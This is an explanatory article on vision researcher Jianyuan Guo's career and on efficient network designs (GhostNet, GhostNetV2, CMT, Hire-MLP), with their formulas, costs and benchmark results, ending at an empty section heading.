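# Jianyuan Guo: Education, Research Posts and Work on Efficient Vision Models

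## Who is Jianyuan Guo, and where has Guo studied and worked?

Jianyuan Guo is a computer vision researcher and an assistant professor of computer science at City University of Hong Kong. Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with images, in tasks such as naming what a photograph shows, drawing a box around each object in it, and working out which pixels belong to each object. Neural networks, which learn these tasks from examples, do them well but need a lot of arithmetic. Guo's research is mostly about getting the same accuracy with less computation.

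Guo co-authored GhostNet, a network light enough to run on phones, and is first author of CMT and Hire-MLP, two later networks that combine local detail with information from the whole image. In 2024 Guo and colleagues worked on "superalignment", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They took an approach that other researchers had developed mainly for language models and tried it on image recognition.

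### Career

*GhostNet* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2019) dates from Guo's time at Peking University, which it lists as Guo's only affiliation, along with a university email address. Guo's entry on City University of Hong Kong's *Academic Staff* page includes a bachelor's and a master's degree from Peking. Guo may well have been a master's student when the paper came out, but this is a guess because the entry gives no years.

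By 2021 Guo was affiliated with both the University of Sydney and Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, according to *CMT* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2021) and *Hire-MLP* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2021). The lab is the artificial intelligence research arm of Huawei, a Chinese company that makes phones and telecommunications equipment and so has a use for networks that run on phones. The lab published GhostNet's code under its own name. One of the two versions of CMT's code is for MindSpore, Huawei's software for building neural networks.

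Guo held both affiliations until at least February 2024, when *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) again listed Huawei and Sydney. Guo's time at the two institutions therefore overlapped. Guo was presumably a doctoral student at Sydney. Guo's job title at Huawei and joining date are unconfirmed. Guo used a Huawei email address on both 2021 papers, but interns can have those as well as permanent staff.

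The University of Sydney's library added Guo's doctoral thesis to its collection on 7 April 2025. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, May 2025) lists Guo in the Department of Computer Science at City University of Hong Kong. The university's staff page confirms the post and gives Guo's title as assistant professor. Guo probably took up the post between February 2024 and May 2025, though affiliations on papers can lag behind a move.

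Several researchers often share the same romanised Chinese name, but there is good evidence that this is one person. The superalignment paper and the 2025 survey give the same personal email address for Guo, and the degrees on the staff page fit the earlier affiliations. The code for CMT, Hire-MLP and the superalignment paper is under the account name "ggjy". Guo's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, has the same account name, and the survey is the only paper on it.

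Guo's stated interests have widened. The staff page lists computer vision and efficient neural networks, along with natural language processing and "multimodal understanding", meaning work with several kinds of input at once. The survey reflects these newer interests. GhostNet and its successors need little computation to run, whereas the survey is about making large language models cheaper to train. Hao and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 355 years of processor time and cost $4.6 million.

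Storing numbers less precisely is one way to cut such bills. Training traditionally uses 32 bits for each number, and using 16 halves the memory. Nvidia's recent chips can use far fewer, down to 4 bits in the Blackwell generation. But a network learns through an enormous number of tiny corrections, which rounding can erase. If the nearest storable values are 0 and 1, a correction of 0.1 is always rounded to 0 and lost. Stochastic rounding, one of the remedies in the survey, rounds 0.1 to 1 with a 10% chance and to 0 otherwise, so the average is correct. Few systems lower the precision everywhere. The Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3, which Hao and colleagues credit with the first industrial-scale success in 8-bit floating-point training, still kept a master copy of its weights (the numbers a network learns) in 32 bits.

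The survey's contribution is to sort a scattered literature into three groups by number format: integers and fixed-point numbers, floating-point numbers, and custom formats. Among the papers it covers from 2015 to 2024, integer methods became more common over the decade, floating-point methods increased recently, and fixed-point methods declined. The survey offers no new training method, and Guo is second of nine authors, so it is mainly evidence of where Guo's interests have gone.

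### The doctoral thesis

Guo wrote the thesis, *Neural Architecture Design and Compression for Efficient Vision Perception* (Guo, 2025), in Sydney's School of Computer Science under Chang Xu. It concerns vision networks that have to run on smartphones, smartwatches, robots and self-driving cars. These devices have little computing power to spare, and large networks also use a lot of energy. Guo addresses this by designing networks that need less arithmetic and by compression, which here means training a small network to do nearly as well as a large one.

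For network design, the abstract describes a hybrid of two older kinds of network and the replacement of conventional components with simpler, fully connected layers. It presents these as one architecture, but they match two separate published networks, CMT for the hybrid and Hire-MLP for the fully connected layers. The abstract doesn't mention GhostNet, which makes sense because that paper predates Guo's Sydney affiliation and has a different first author.

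Guo also looked for a single model that could handle many vision tasks, both high-level, such as recognising objects, and low-level, such as cleaning up a noisy picture. A separate network for each task is wasteful on a small device, but general models tend to need huge amounts of training data, so in this part of the thesis Guo aimed to use less. The published version is probably *Data-efficient Large Vision Models through Sequential Autoregression* (2024). "Autoregression" means producing a sequence piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, as a language model predicts the next word. In the superalignment paper, Guo and colleagues cite an earlier large vision model, by Bai and colleagues (2023), that handles a range of image tasks as sequences in this way.

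Another part of the thesis covers multimodal fusion, which merges different kinds of input, such as a colour photograph and a map of how far away each point is, to give a fuller picture of a scene. Comparing everything in one input with everything in the other takes a lot of computation. Guo proposed a framework that needs less, probably the one published as *GeminiFusion* (2024). The rest of the thesis covers knowledge distillation, the training of one network to imitate another, and includes a method for object detectors that learns from the background of an image as well as from the objects.

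### Collaborators

Three people appear with Guo on GhostNet, CMT, Hire-MLP and the superalignment paper alike: Chang Xu of the University of Sydney, and Kai Han and Yunhe Wang of Noah's Ark Lab. So Guo was already working with Xu, the later supervisor, while still at Peking, and the author list of GhostNet already joined the three institutions of Guo's early career. That may be how Guo came to Sydney and Huawei, though it is conjecture. (Two other Xus, Chunjing Xu of Huawei and Chao Xu of Peking University, are co-authors on one paper each and easy to confuse with the supervisor.)

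Han is first author of GhostNet, and Guo is fourth of six. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work, and two authors who contributed equally can share first authorship. Guo shares it on Hire-MLP with Yehui Tang, a frequent co-author who was then affiliated with both Huawei and Peking University. Double affiliations like Guo's were evidently not unusual in this group. Guo also shares first authorship of the superalignment paper with Hanting Chen of Huawei. Wang is the corresponding author, the contact for readers, on that paper and shares the role with Xu on Hire-MLP. Zhiwei Hao, another regular co-author, is at Beijing Institute of Technology and led the low-precision survey.

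### The basic concepts

Most of Guo's networks are backbones. A backbone is the main part of a vision network and turns an image into features. A smaller part on top uses those features to classify the image or find the objects in it. Guo and colleagues argue that backbones trained on a large set of labelled photographs should be called "vision foundation models" because, with some further training, the same backbone can classify images, detect objects or outline them.

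In a convolutional network, the features take the form of feature maps, grids of numbers that each show where in the image the network has detected one learned pattern, an edge for instance. A convolution makes new maps from old ones by sliding a small learned filter over them and combining nearby values. Han and colleagues give its cost as

$$n \cdot h' \cdot w' \cdot c \cdot k^2$$

operations, where $c$ is the number of maps going in, $n$ the number coming out, $h' \times w'$ the size of each new map and $k \times k$ the size of the filter. With 256 maps in and 256 out, a 14 × 14 grid and 3 × 3 filters, that makes about 116 million. A depthwise convolution filters each map separately, so the factor $c$ drops out and the same layer needs only about 450,000. The catch is that nothing passes from one map to another, and designers have to add a different layer to mix them.

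Convolution has a narrow view, since each filter covers only a small neighbourhood. Transformers, which came to vision from language processing, get round this with self-attention, an operation by which every patch of the image can draw information from every other patch. The first vision transformer cut a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches. From each patch the network computes a query (what the patch is looking for), a key (what it has to offer) and a value (the information it passes on). Stacked into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, these give

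$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^{T}$ scores every query against every key, and dividing by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each patch receives an average of all the values using those weights. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of patches, so 196 patches require 38,416 scores. An image of 1333 × 800 pixels, a size that Guo and colleagues cite as typical of a standard object detection dataset, would require about 17 million scores with patches of the same size.

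An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a stack of fully connected layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Some vision networks use MLPs instead of self-attention. An MLP's weights stay fixed after training, while self-attention computes new weights for each image, which is more flexible but slower.

Researchers usually state how much computation a model needs in FLOPs, here the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one image. This count is convenient because it does not depend on the machine, but for the same reason it does not determine actual speed, which is measured as throughput, the number of images processed per second on given hardware. In a comparison in the Hire-MLP paper by Guo and colleagues, the convolutional networks RegNetY-4GF and EfficientNet-B4 needed almost the same number of FLOPs (4.0 billion and 4.2 billion), but RegNetY-4GF processed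 1,157 images a second and EfficientNet-B4 only 349.

EfficientNet-B4, the slower network, was more accurate than RegNetY-4GF. Accuracy is usually measured on ImageNet, a dataset with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's top prediction is correct. EfficientNet-B4 scored 82.9% and RegNetY-4GF 81.0%, a difference of 950 validation images.

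## How does GhostNet cut the cost of a vision network?

GhostNet makes only some of each layer's feature maps by ordinary convolution and derives the rest from them with filters that need very little computation. Guo is fourth of six authors on the original paper and co-authored two follow-up papers that address weaknesses in the design: *GhostNets on Heterogeneous Devices via Cheap Operations* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2022), as fourth of seven authors, and *GhostNetV2* (Tang, Han and colleagues, 2022), as third of six. None of the three papers lists each author's contributions, so Guo's share in the ideas is unknown.

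### Near-duplicate feature maps

The idea for GhostNet came from the feature maps inside ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Many of these maps come in nearly identical pairs, as if one were a "ghost" of the other. Pruning methods shrink a network by removing parts it can do without. Han and colleagues suspected that the near-duplicates help a network work well, so they kept them and looked for a way to produce them with less computation.

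In a small test, they took three such pairs from an early part of ResNet-50 and trained a depthwise filter to turn one map of each pair into the other. With 3 × 3 filters the mean squared errors were 0.0033, 0.0112 and 0.0243, and larger filters hardly reduced them. Even a 1 × 1 filter, which can do little more than rescale a map, had errors of only 0.0040, 0.0121 and 0.0250.

Han and colleagues call these errors "extremely small", but they don't give the range of values in the maps, so the figures are hard to judge. They also chose the pairs for their similar appearance. The 2022 paper adds that the similarity holds for most of 1,000 randomly sampled ImageNet images. Whole networks provide better evidence, because they lose little accuracy when filters that need little computation produce half their maps.

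### The Ghost module

Suppose a layer must produce $n$ feature maps. A Ghost module first makes $m = n/s$ "intrinsic" maps by ordinary convolution, where $s$ is a small whole number that the designer chooses. It outputs each intrinsic map unchanged and also applies $s-1$ depthwise filters of size $d \times d$ to it, each of which produces one ghost map. Each intrinsic map therefore yields $s$ output maps, for a total of $n$, so the module can replace a convolution in an existing network without changes to the next layer.

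With $c$ maps going in and $k \times k$ filters in the ordinary convolution, the theoretical speed-up is

$$r_s = \frac{n \cdot h' \cdot w' \cdot c \cdot k^2}{\frac{n}{s} \cdot h' \cdot w' \cdot c \cdot k^2 + (s-1) \cdot \frac{n}{s} \cdot h' \cdot w' \cdot d^2} = \frac{s\,c\,k^2}{c\,k^2 + (s-1)\,d^2} \approx s.$$

The ghost maps add very little to the cost because their term, $(s-1)\,d^2$, has no factor $c$.

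In a layer with 256 input maps, 256 output maps, 3 × 3 filters throughout and $s = 2$, an ordinary convolution needs 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 multiplications for each position in the grid. The Ghost module needs 294,912 for its 128 intrinsic maps and only 1,152 for the 128 ghosts, for a total of 296,064, which is 1.99 times fewer. GhostNet itself uses 1 × 1 filters for the ordinary convolution. These need a ninth as many multiplications as 3 × 3 filters, so the ghosts make up more of the total, and the count falls from 65,536 to 33,920, a factor of about 1.93.

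Han and colleagues put Ghost modules into an older network, VGG-16, and tested several settings on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. With $s = 2$, computation fell from 313 million to 158 million FLOPs and accuracy barely changed, from 93.6% to 93.7%. With $s = 5$, computation fell to 65 million FLOPs, but accuracy dropped to 92.9%. A size of 3 × 3 worked best for the low-computation filters.

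The same swap in ResNet-50, with $s = 2$, cut the FLOPs by nearly half, from 4.1 billion to 2.2 billion, and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.3% to 75.0%. When Han and colleagues timed this swap on an Intel processor for the 2022 paper, the time per image fell by only 18%, from 158 to 129 milliseconds.

### From module to network

GhostNet follows the layout of MobileNetV3, Google's 2019 network for phones, but replaces its building block with the Ghost bottleneck, which consists of two Ghost modules in a row. The first increases the number of maps, for example from 160 to 960, and the second reduces it again. A shortcut adds the block's input to its output. Where the maps need to be smaller, a depthwise convolution between the two modules moves two positions at a time, which halves their height and width.

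The network stacks 16 of these blocks. Designers can make it larger or smaller by multiplying the number of maps in every layer by a width factor, so GhostNet 1.3× has 1.3 times as many maps as the basic version. The amount of computation grows roughly with the square of this factor.

The 2022 paper compares GhostNet with versions of MobileNetV3 that need similar computation. The times are for processing one image on a phone with an ARM processor.

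| Network | Weights (millions) | FLOPs (millions) | Phone time (ms) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostNet 0.5× | 2.6 | 42 | 10.8 | 66.2% |
| MobileNetV3 Large 0.35× | 2.2 | 40 | 11.8 | 64.2% |
| GhostNet 1.0× | 5.2 | 141 | 31.1 | 73.9% |
| MobileNetV3 Large 0.75× | 4.0 | 155 | 32.2 | 73.3% |
| GhostNet 1.3× | 7.3 | 226 | 46.9 | 75.7% |
| MobileNetV3 Large 1.0× | 5.4 | 219 | 46.4 | 75.2% |

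GhostNet was more accurate at every size, though at the largest size the lead was only half a percentage point, or 250 validation images. The original paper presents the advantage as one of speed, with a GhostNet of 75.0% accuracy taking about 40 milliseconds and a MobileNetV3 of similar accuracy taking about 45.

GhostNet also has more weights than the networks it was compared with, which could explain some of its lead in accuracy. To check this, Han and colleagues built four networks without Ghost modules but with similar FLOPs. Two had as many weights as GhostNet 0.5× and two had extra layers. The deeper ones reached only 62.3% and 61.0%. The best of the four, which used smaller input images, reached 65.7%, against 66.2% for GhostNet, so the Ghost modules seem to help, but perhaps not by much.

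Results were similar for object detection. Han and colleagues used GhostNet 1.1× as the backbone of two detectors and tested them on COCO, a standard detection dataset. They measured mean average precision, which reflects how well a detector finds, locates and labels objects. With the RetinaNet detector, GhostNet scored 26.6%, against 26.4% for MobileNetV3 and 26.7% for the older MobileNetV2. With Faster R-CNN, GhostNet and MobileNetV3 tied at 26.9%, behind MobileNetV2 at 27.5%. GhostNet needed less computation, at 164 million FLOPs against 219 million for MobileNetV3 and 300 million for MobileNetV2. This made a modest difference on a phone, where the 2022 paper reported times of 2.5 seconds for GhostNet, 2.8 for MobileNetV3 and 2.7 for MobileNetV2.

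### A version for GPUs

GhostNet's depthwise filters are less efficient on a graphics processor (GPU), which is fast because it does many calculations at once. A depthwise convolution uses each number it fetches from memory in far fewer calculations than an ordinary convolution does, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data.

In the 2022 paper, Han and colleagues therefore kept the original module for ordinary processors (CPUs) and designed a "G-Ghost stage" for GPUs. A stage is a series of blocks whose maps are all the same size. In ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, some maps from the last block of a stage closely resemble maps from the first block. A G-Ghost stage sends only some of the maps, usually half, through the whole series. It derives the rest from the first block's output with an ordinary convolution that needs little computation. The GPU then has fewer intermediate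 maps to store and fetch, and the total size of the maps predicts GPU speed better than FLOPs do.

Ghost maps made this way lack the information that the later blocks would have added. To recover some of that information, a "mix" step averages each intermediate map to a single number, passes these numbers through a fully connected layer and adds the result to the ghost maps.

On an Nvidia V100 GPU, the change cut the time ResNet-34 took to process a batch of 64 images from 29.1 to 24.5 milliseconds, while accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 73.1%. Making the network narrower instead saved about as much time but reduced accuracy to 71.7%. For RegNetX-3.2GF, a more efficient network, the time fell from 59.1 to 44.4 milliseconds and accuracy from 78.2% to 77.8%. Without the mix step, accuracy would have been 76.8%. EfficientNet-B3, which has the same 1.8 billion FLOPs as the modified RegNetX, took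 88.4 milliseconds.

Han and colleagues built a mobile network, G-GhostNet, from these stages. It is fast on GPUs but needs more FLOPs than its competitors and is slower on CPUs, so developers have to choose a version for their hardware.

### Long-range information in GhostNetV2

Another weakness is that GhostNet produces its intrinsic maps with 1 × 1 filters, which combine values from different maps at one position without using neighbouring positions. Only the ghost half of a module's output adds spatial information, from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood.

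Self-attention would supply information from the whole image, but it is slow on phones. When Tang and colleagues added a version of it to GhostNet, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 74.4% and FLOPs rose by only about a fifth, but the time per image on a Huawei P30 phone rose from 31.1 to 72.3 milliseconds. They attribute the slowdown to repeatedly splitting and rearranging data, which hardly affects the FLOPs count.

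Their alternative is decoupled fully connected (DFC) attention. A fully connected layer over a 56 × 56 map would need about 9.8 million weighted links to connect each of its 3,136 positions to every other. DFC attention instead combines the values along each column, then combines the results along each row. This uses about 350,000 links and still lets information travel between any two positions. The network scales the results to roughly between 0 and 1, then multiplies the Ghost module's output by them to strengthen or weaken each value.

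Tang and colleagues implement the attention with long, thin depthwise filters, which phone software handles well, on maps shrunk to half their height and width. The longest filters they tried covered 11 positions, so a single step reaches far across the larger maps but doesn't span the whole image. They apply the attention only to the first Ghost module in each block, where it raised accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 0.9 when applied to the second instead.

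GhostNetV2 reached 75.3% accuracy with 167 million FLOPs and took 37.5 milliseconds on the phone. A GhostNet widened to use the same amount of computation reached 74.5%. GhostNetV2 also did better than the widened GhostNet at detection on COCO (22.3% against 21.8%, with a different detector from the earlier tests) and at labelling every pixel of a scene (35.5% against 34.2%). DFC attention also improved MobileNetV2, which doesn't use Ghost modules, from 72.8% to 75.4%, though with somewhat more computation.

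### Comparison with current mobile backbones

The Ghost networks are no longer among the most accurate for their speed on most hardware, but GhostNetV2 is still very fast on some phones. In *CPUBone*, a paper about their own design, Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni (2026) timed GhostNetV2 and newer backbones on three CPUs, one image at a time.

| Network | Operations (millions) | Raspberry Pi 5 (ms) | Pixel 7 Pro phone (ms) | Intel Xeon (ms) | Top-1 accuracy |
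|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostNetV2 1.0× | 183 | 35.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 75.3% |
| FasterNet-T1 | 850 | 32.8 | 24.4 | 6.3 | 76.2% |
| RepViT-M0.9 | 816 | 40.8 | 35.1 | 10.2 | 77.4% |
| CPUBone-B0 | 519 | 24.2 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 77.6% |

CPUBone-B0 was both faster and more accurate than GhostNetV2 on the Raspberry Pi and the Intel processor, despite needing nearly three times as many operations. On the Pixel, GhostNetV2 took less than half as long as any of the other models. It is unclear why its lead is so large on that one device.

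These measurements also suggest that depthwise convolutions can be a problem on CPUs as well as GPUs. On the Raspberry Pi's CPU, blocks built around ordinary convolutions performed about 40 times as many operations per millisecond as depthwise blocks. In a test of simplified networks in *Beyond MACs* (Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni, 2026), a depthwise network with 42 million operations took 17.7 milliseconds on the same kind of CPU, while one with ordinary convolutions and 463 million operations took 12.6. On an iPhone 13, however, the depthwise network was slightly faster. Nottebaum and colleagues list GhostNet among earlier designs based on the assumption that fewer operations mean greater speed, which is a little unfair because the GhostNet papers include times measured on phones.

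Some of the accuracy gap comes from training methods. *GhostNetV3* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which Guo did not co-author, runs the same network on the phone as GhostNetV2 but uses better training, including knowledge distillation from a much larger network. This raised accuracy from 75.3% to 77.1%, close to RepViT-M0.9 and CPUBone-B0 in the table. The same training methods also added 3 points to MobileNetV2's accuracy, and they might improve the newer networks too, since those networks' figures in the table come from training without distillation.

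GhostNet does less well when researchers give every network about the same number of weights. Zhang, Ding and Liu (2025), in *Beyond ImageNet*, trained 11 small networks from scratch on seven datasets, most with about 2.5 million weights. GhostNet came eighth, scoring 0.521 on a measure that runs up to 1 and rewards networks that do well on all the datasets. MobileNet scored 0.706 and EfficientNet 0.962. GhostNet's weakest result was on indoor scenes, where it was right 41% of the time and MobileNet 51%. Matching the number of weights puts GhostNet at a disadvantage because it tends to use extra weights to save computation, but it also needed more FLOPs than MobileNet in this test. EfficientNet's lead over GhostNet is less clear-cut, because it used about 70% more FLOPs.

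Researchers still use GhostNetV2 as a baseline for specialised tasks, usually after pretraining it on ImageNet. On photographs of tree bark, *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) reports 93.7% for GhostNetV2 and 96.9% for a small version of MobileNetV4, the 2024 successor to MobileNetV3. The small MobileNetV4 has about half as many weights as GhostNetV2. On plant diseases, *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports 98.9% for GhostNetV2 and 99.0% for the same MobileNetV4.

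A newer design is not always better, however. Shahriar (2026) compared nine small networks on three datasets in *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, but did not include GhostNet. A small MobileNetV3, from the same year as GhostNet, beat a small MobileNetV4 on all three datasets by 0.16 to 1.04 points, with a third of the operations.

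## How do CMT and Hire-MLP combine local detail with the whole image?

CMT places small convolutions around a reduced form of self-attention, while Hire-MLP regroups image patches so that ordinary fully connected layers can mix them. Both papers appeared at CVPR 2022, a major computer vision conference.

CMT and Hire-MLP address the same problem. Convolutions capture local detail but cover only a small area at a time, while self-attention covers the whole image but requires a lot of computation. In the CMT paper, Guo and colleagues also criticize the first vision transformers for turning each 16 × 16 square of pixels directly into a list of numbers, which loses some of the structure inside the square. They further object that the grid of patches stays the same size throughout the network, because object detectors work better with feature maps at several scales.

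MLP-Mixer, a Google network from 2021, does not use self-attention. It arranges the image as a table with a row for each patch and a column for each feature, then alternates between mixing the features within each patch and mixing each feature across patches. The layer that mixes across patches has a fixed number of inputs, so if it was trained on the 196 patches of a 224 × 224 image, it cannot take the 784 patches of an image twice as high and wide. That makes MLP-Mixer a poor backbone for object detection, where images are usually larger and vary in size.

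### The CMT block

CMT begins with three small convolutions that together halve the height and width of the image. Each of the four stages that follow starts by halving them again, so a 224 × 224 image produces grids of 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7. In the standard version, CMT-S, the number of feature maps doubles at each stage, from 64 to 512. The stages contain 3, 3, 16 and 3 blocks, and every block has the same three parts.

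The block starts with a **local perception unit**, a 3 × 3 depthwise convolution whose result the network adds to the original input:

$$\text{LPU}(X) = \text{DWConv}(X) + X.$$

The convolution in CMT gives each position some information about its neighbours. Earlier transformers attached a unique code to each patch to mark its place, so the network could represent the same object differently after it moved. A convolution avoids this problem because it applies the same filter everywhere.

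Next comes **lightweight self-attention**. Every position still produces a query, but a $k \times k$ depthwise convolution that moves $k$ positions at a time shrinks the grids of keys and values. The formula is otherwise the usual one, with the smaller tables $K'$ and $V'$ and a learned term $B$ for the relative positions of queries and keys:

$$\text{LightAttn}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B\right)V'.$$

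The saving is largest in stage 1, where the grid has $n = 56 \times 56 = 3{,}136$ positions and each position has $d = 64$ numbers. In ordinary self-attention, the part of the cost that grows with the square of $n$ is

$$2n^2d = 2 \times 3{,}136^2 \times 64 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion operations}.$$

CMT uses $k = 8$ here, which reduces the keys to a 7 × 7 grid. Each query is then compared with 49 keys instead of 3,136, and the quadratic term falls by a factor of 64, to about 20 million operations. The whole block needs about 158 million operations by the paper's formulas, while a standard transformer block of the same size needs 1.41 billion.

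The later stages use $k = 4$, 2 and 1, so every stage has 49 keys. The stage 4 grid is already 7 × 7, so it needs no shrinking, and the quadratic term is less than 2% of the block's computation. The drawback is that queries in the early stages see only a coarse summary of the image, with each key representing a group of up to 8 × 8 positions, so fine detail has to come from the convolutions.

The last part is the inverted residual feed-forward network. A standard transformer block ends with two fully connected layers that increase the number of values at each position fourfold and then reduce it again, without using neighbouring positions. CMT inserts a 3 × 3 depthwise convolution between these layers, with a shortcut around it.

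### Accuracy of CMT

With 4.0 billion FLOPs, CMT-S reached 83.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, 0.6 points higher than EfficientNet-B4, which uses slightly more computation. Guo and colleagues also made smaller and larger versions by changing the number of layers and feature maps and the image size together. Their accuracy ranges from 79.1% with 0.6 billion FLOPs to 84.8% with 19.5 billion.

To find out which changes mattered, Guo and his colleagues started from DeiT-S, a plain vision transformer of similar size, and added the parts of CMT-S one at a time.

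| Network | FLOPs (billions) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 4.6 | 79.8% |
| With four stages and lightweight attention | 3.7 | 81.4% |
| + convolutions at the start | 3.9 | 81.9% |
| + local perception unit | 3.9 | 82.7% |
| + inverted residual feed-forward network | 3.9 | 83.3% |
| + extra layer before the classifier | 4.0 | 83.5% |

The four-stage layout, which convolutional networks had used for years, brought the largest single gain. The two convolutional parts of the block added 1.4 points of accuracy between them, but they needed their shortcuts to do so. Without a shortcut, the local perception unit raised accuracy by 0.1 points, and the new feed-forward network lowered it by 0.2. The experiment doesn't show whether shrinking the keys and values reduces accuracy, because Guo and colleagues introduced that change together with the four stages.

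As the backbone of a RetinaNet object detector, CMT-S scored 44.3% mean average precision on COCO, compared with 41.5% for Swin-T. Swin-T is a transformer that saves computation by restricting self-attention to small windows.

### How Hire-MLP rearranges patches

Hire-MLP is short for "hierarchical rearrangement" MLP. Its fully connected layers only mix features within a list, so their size doesn't depend on the number of patches in the image. The network combines information from several patches by putting their features into one list before mixing.

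A column of four patches, numbered 1 to 4, can be divided into the regions {1, 2} and {3, 4}. In the *inner-region rearrangement*, the network joins the features of patches 1 and 2 end to end, passes the combined list through two fully connected layers and splits the result back into two patches. It does the same to patches 3 and 4 with the same weights. Patch 1 then contains information from patch 2, but none from patches 3 and 4.

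The *cross-region rearrangement* fixes this by moving every patch down one place and the last one to the top. The order becomes 4, 1, 2, 3, so the regions are now {4, 1} and {2, 3}. The network mixes the patches within each region, then moves them back. Patch 4 already held information from patch 3, and patch 1 from patch 2, so all four patches now have information from the whole column.

Real columns are longer, with 56 patches in the first stage, so information needs more rounds to travel along them. Hire-MLP shifts the patches in every second block, and the grid shrinks from stage to stage, which shortens the distances. Information spreads across the whole image more gradually than in CMT, where self-attention spans the full grid in every block.

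Each block handles columns and rows in separate branches. A third branch mixes the features of each patch alone, and the network adds the three results together. For a grid of $H \times W$ patches with $C$ features each, these branches need

$$3HWC^2$$

operations, so twice as many patches need only twice as much computation. Larger regions don't increase the number of operations, because the first of the two fully connected layers always compresses the list to $C/2$ numbers. They do need more weights.

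### Accuracy of Hire-MLP

Hire-MLP-Small scored 82.1% on ImageNet with 4.2 billion FLOPs, and the largest version scored 83.8% with 13.4 billion. The earlier MLP-Mixer scored only 76.4% with 12.7 billion. In object detection with RetinaNet, Hire-MLP-Small scored 41.7%, slightly ahead of Swin-T but 2.6 points behind CMT-S, which used the same detector and training schedule.

Guo and colleagues also tested Hire-MLP without each of its rearrangements. Accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.2% without the inner-region step and to 81.2% without the cross-region step, so local mixing mattered more. They tried shuffling patches between regions instead of shifting them. Shuffling disturbs the patches' relative positions, and accuracy was 80.9%, lower than with no exchange between regions.

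Hire-MLP's lead over other MLP designs is small. CycleMLP-B2, which is similar in size, scored 81.6%. Guo and colleagues tried 12 combinations of region sizes, with results from 81.5% to 82.1%, and kept the best, so tuning may explain part of the lead.

### Fewer FLOPs but not always more speed

According to the abstract of the CMT paper, CMT-S needs 14 times fewer FLOPs than DeiT. The comparison is with DeiT-B, a much larger network than DeiT-S, running on 384 × 384 images. DeiT-B needs 55.6 billion FLOPs at that resolution and reaches 83.1% accuracy, so the figure fairly represents how much more computation DeiT needs to come close to CMT-S in accuracy. Compared with DeiT-S, the version nearest in size, CMT-S uses only about 12% fewer FLOPs but is 3.7 points more accurate. According to the paper, CMT-S also beats a detector based on PVT, another transformer, at "less computational cost",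 but the paper's results table lists 231 billion FLOPs for CMT-S and 226 billion for the PVT version.

The models compare differently on throughput than on FLOPs. The two papers report the same speeds for the networks they both include, so their measurements are probably comparable. The Hire-MLP measurements used a single Nvidia V100 GPU.

| Network | FLOPs (billions) | Images per second | Top-1 accuracy |
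|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 4.6 | 940 | 79.8% |
| Hire-MLP-Small | 4.2 | 808 | 82.1% |
| Swin-T | 4.5 | 755 | 81.3% |
| CMT-S | 4.0 | 562 | 83.5% |
| Hire-MLP-Base | 8.1 | 441 | 83.2% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 4.2 | 349 | 82.9% |
| DeiT-B, 384 × 384 images | 55.6 | 86 | 83.1% |

CMT-S needs the fewest FLOPs in the table, but three of the other networks are faster. It is 6.5 times as fast as the large DeiT-B, less than half the speedup expected from the difference in FLOPs. CMT-S is a good choice for anyone who needs its level of accuracy. It is both faster and more accurate than Hire-MLP-Base, so the MLP design has a speed advantage only in the smaller model.

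CMT-S did worse on a phone. In *FastViT*, an Apple paper about a competing hybrid, Vasu, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) timed it on an iPhone 12 Pro, where it took 15.6 milliseconds per image and DeiT-S took 5.3. On an Nvidia desktop GPU, the times were 13.8 and 5.2 milliseconds for a batch of eight. Apple's FastViT-SA36 needs more FLOPs than CMT-S, at 5.6 billion, but took 3.5 milliseconds on the phone and was about as accurate, at 83.6%. To make the comparison fairer, Vasu and colleagues replaced one of CMT's functions that Apple's software supports poorly.

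None of these papers measured which parts of CMT take the most time, but its depthwise convolutions are likely candidates. In stage 1, those in the local perception unit and the feed-forward network account for only about 6% of a block's operations. But Nottebaum and colleagues found that depthwise convolutions took at least 3 times as long per operation as ordinary ones, and up to 34 times as long on a small Nvidia device. They also found that convolutions on large grids, like those in CMT's first stage, tend to be slower than their operation count suggests.

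Shortcuts are another possible cause, because the processor has to keep the input in memory and fetch it again. Vasu and colleagues designed FastViT's main building block so that its shortcut can be merged into a depthwise convolution after training. On 1024 × 1024 images, a test network ran 44% faster on the phone with this block than with a simple alternative that had a shortcut. The shortcut in CMT's local perception unit could be merged in the same way, since adding the input to the output is the same as adding 1 to the middle weight of each filter.

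CMT's reduced attention probably saves time. When Nottebaum and colleagues halved the height and width of the grid on which attention operates, the time for a 64 × 64 grid on a Raspberry Pi fell from 1,808 to 126 milliseconds. CMT would save less, because it shrinks only the keys and values, while they also shrank the queries. On a desktop GPU, the same change made attention slightly slower for grids of 16 × 16 or less, because the added convolutions took more time than the smaller grid saved.

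When images are large, reducing FLOPs can make a model almost proportionally faster. At 2048 × 2048 pixels, the more efficient version of *IronViT* (2026), an image encoder, needs about 45% fewer FLOPs than the version with standard attention. It runs about 1.75 times as fast on a GPU, compared with 1.8 times if speed were inversely proportional to FLOPs.

### Later hybrid and all-MLP designs

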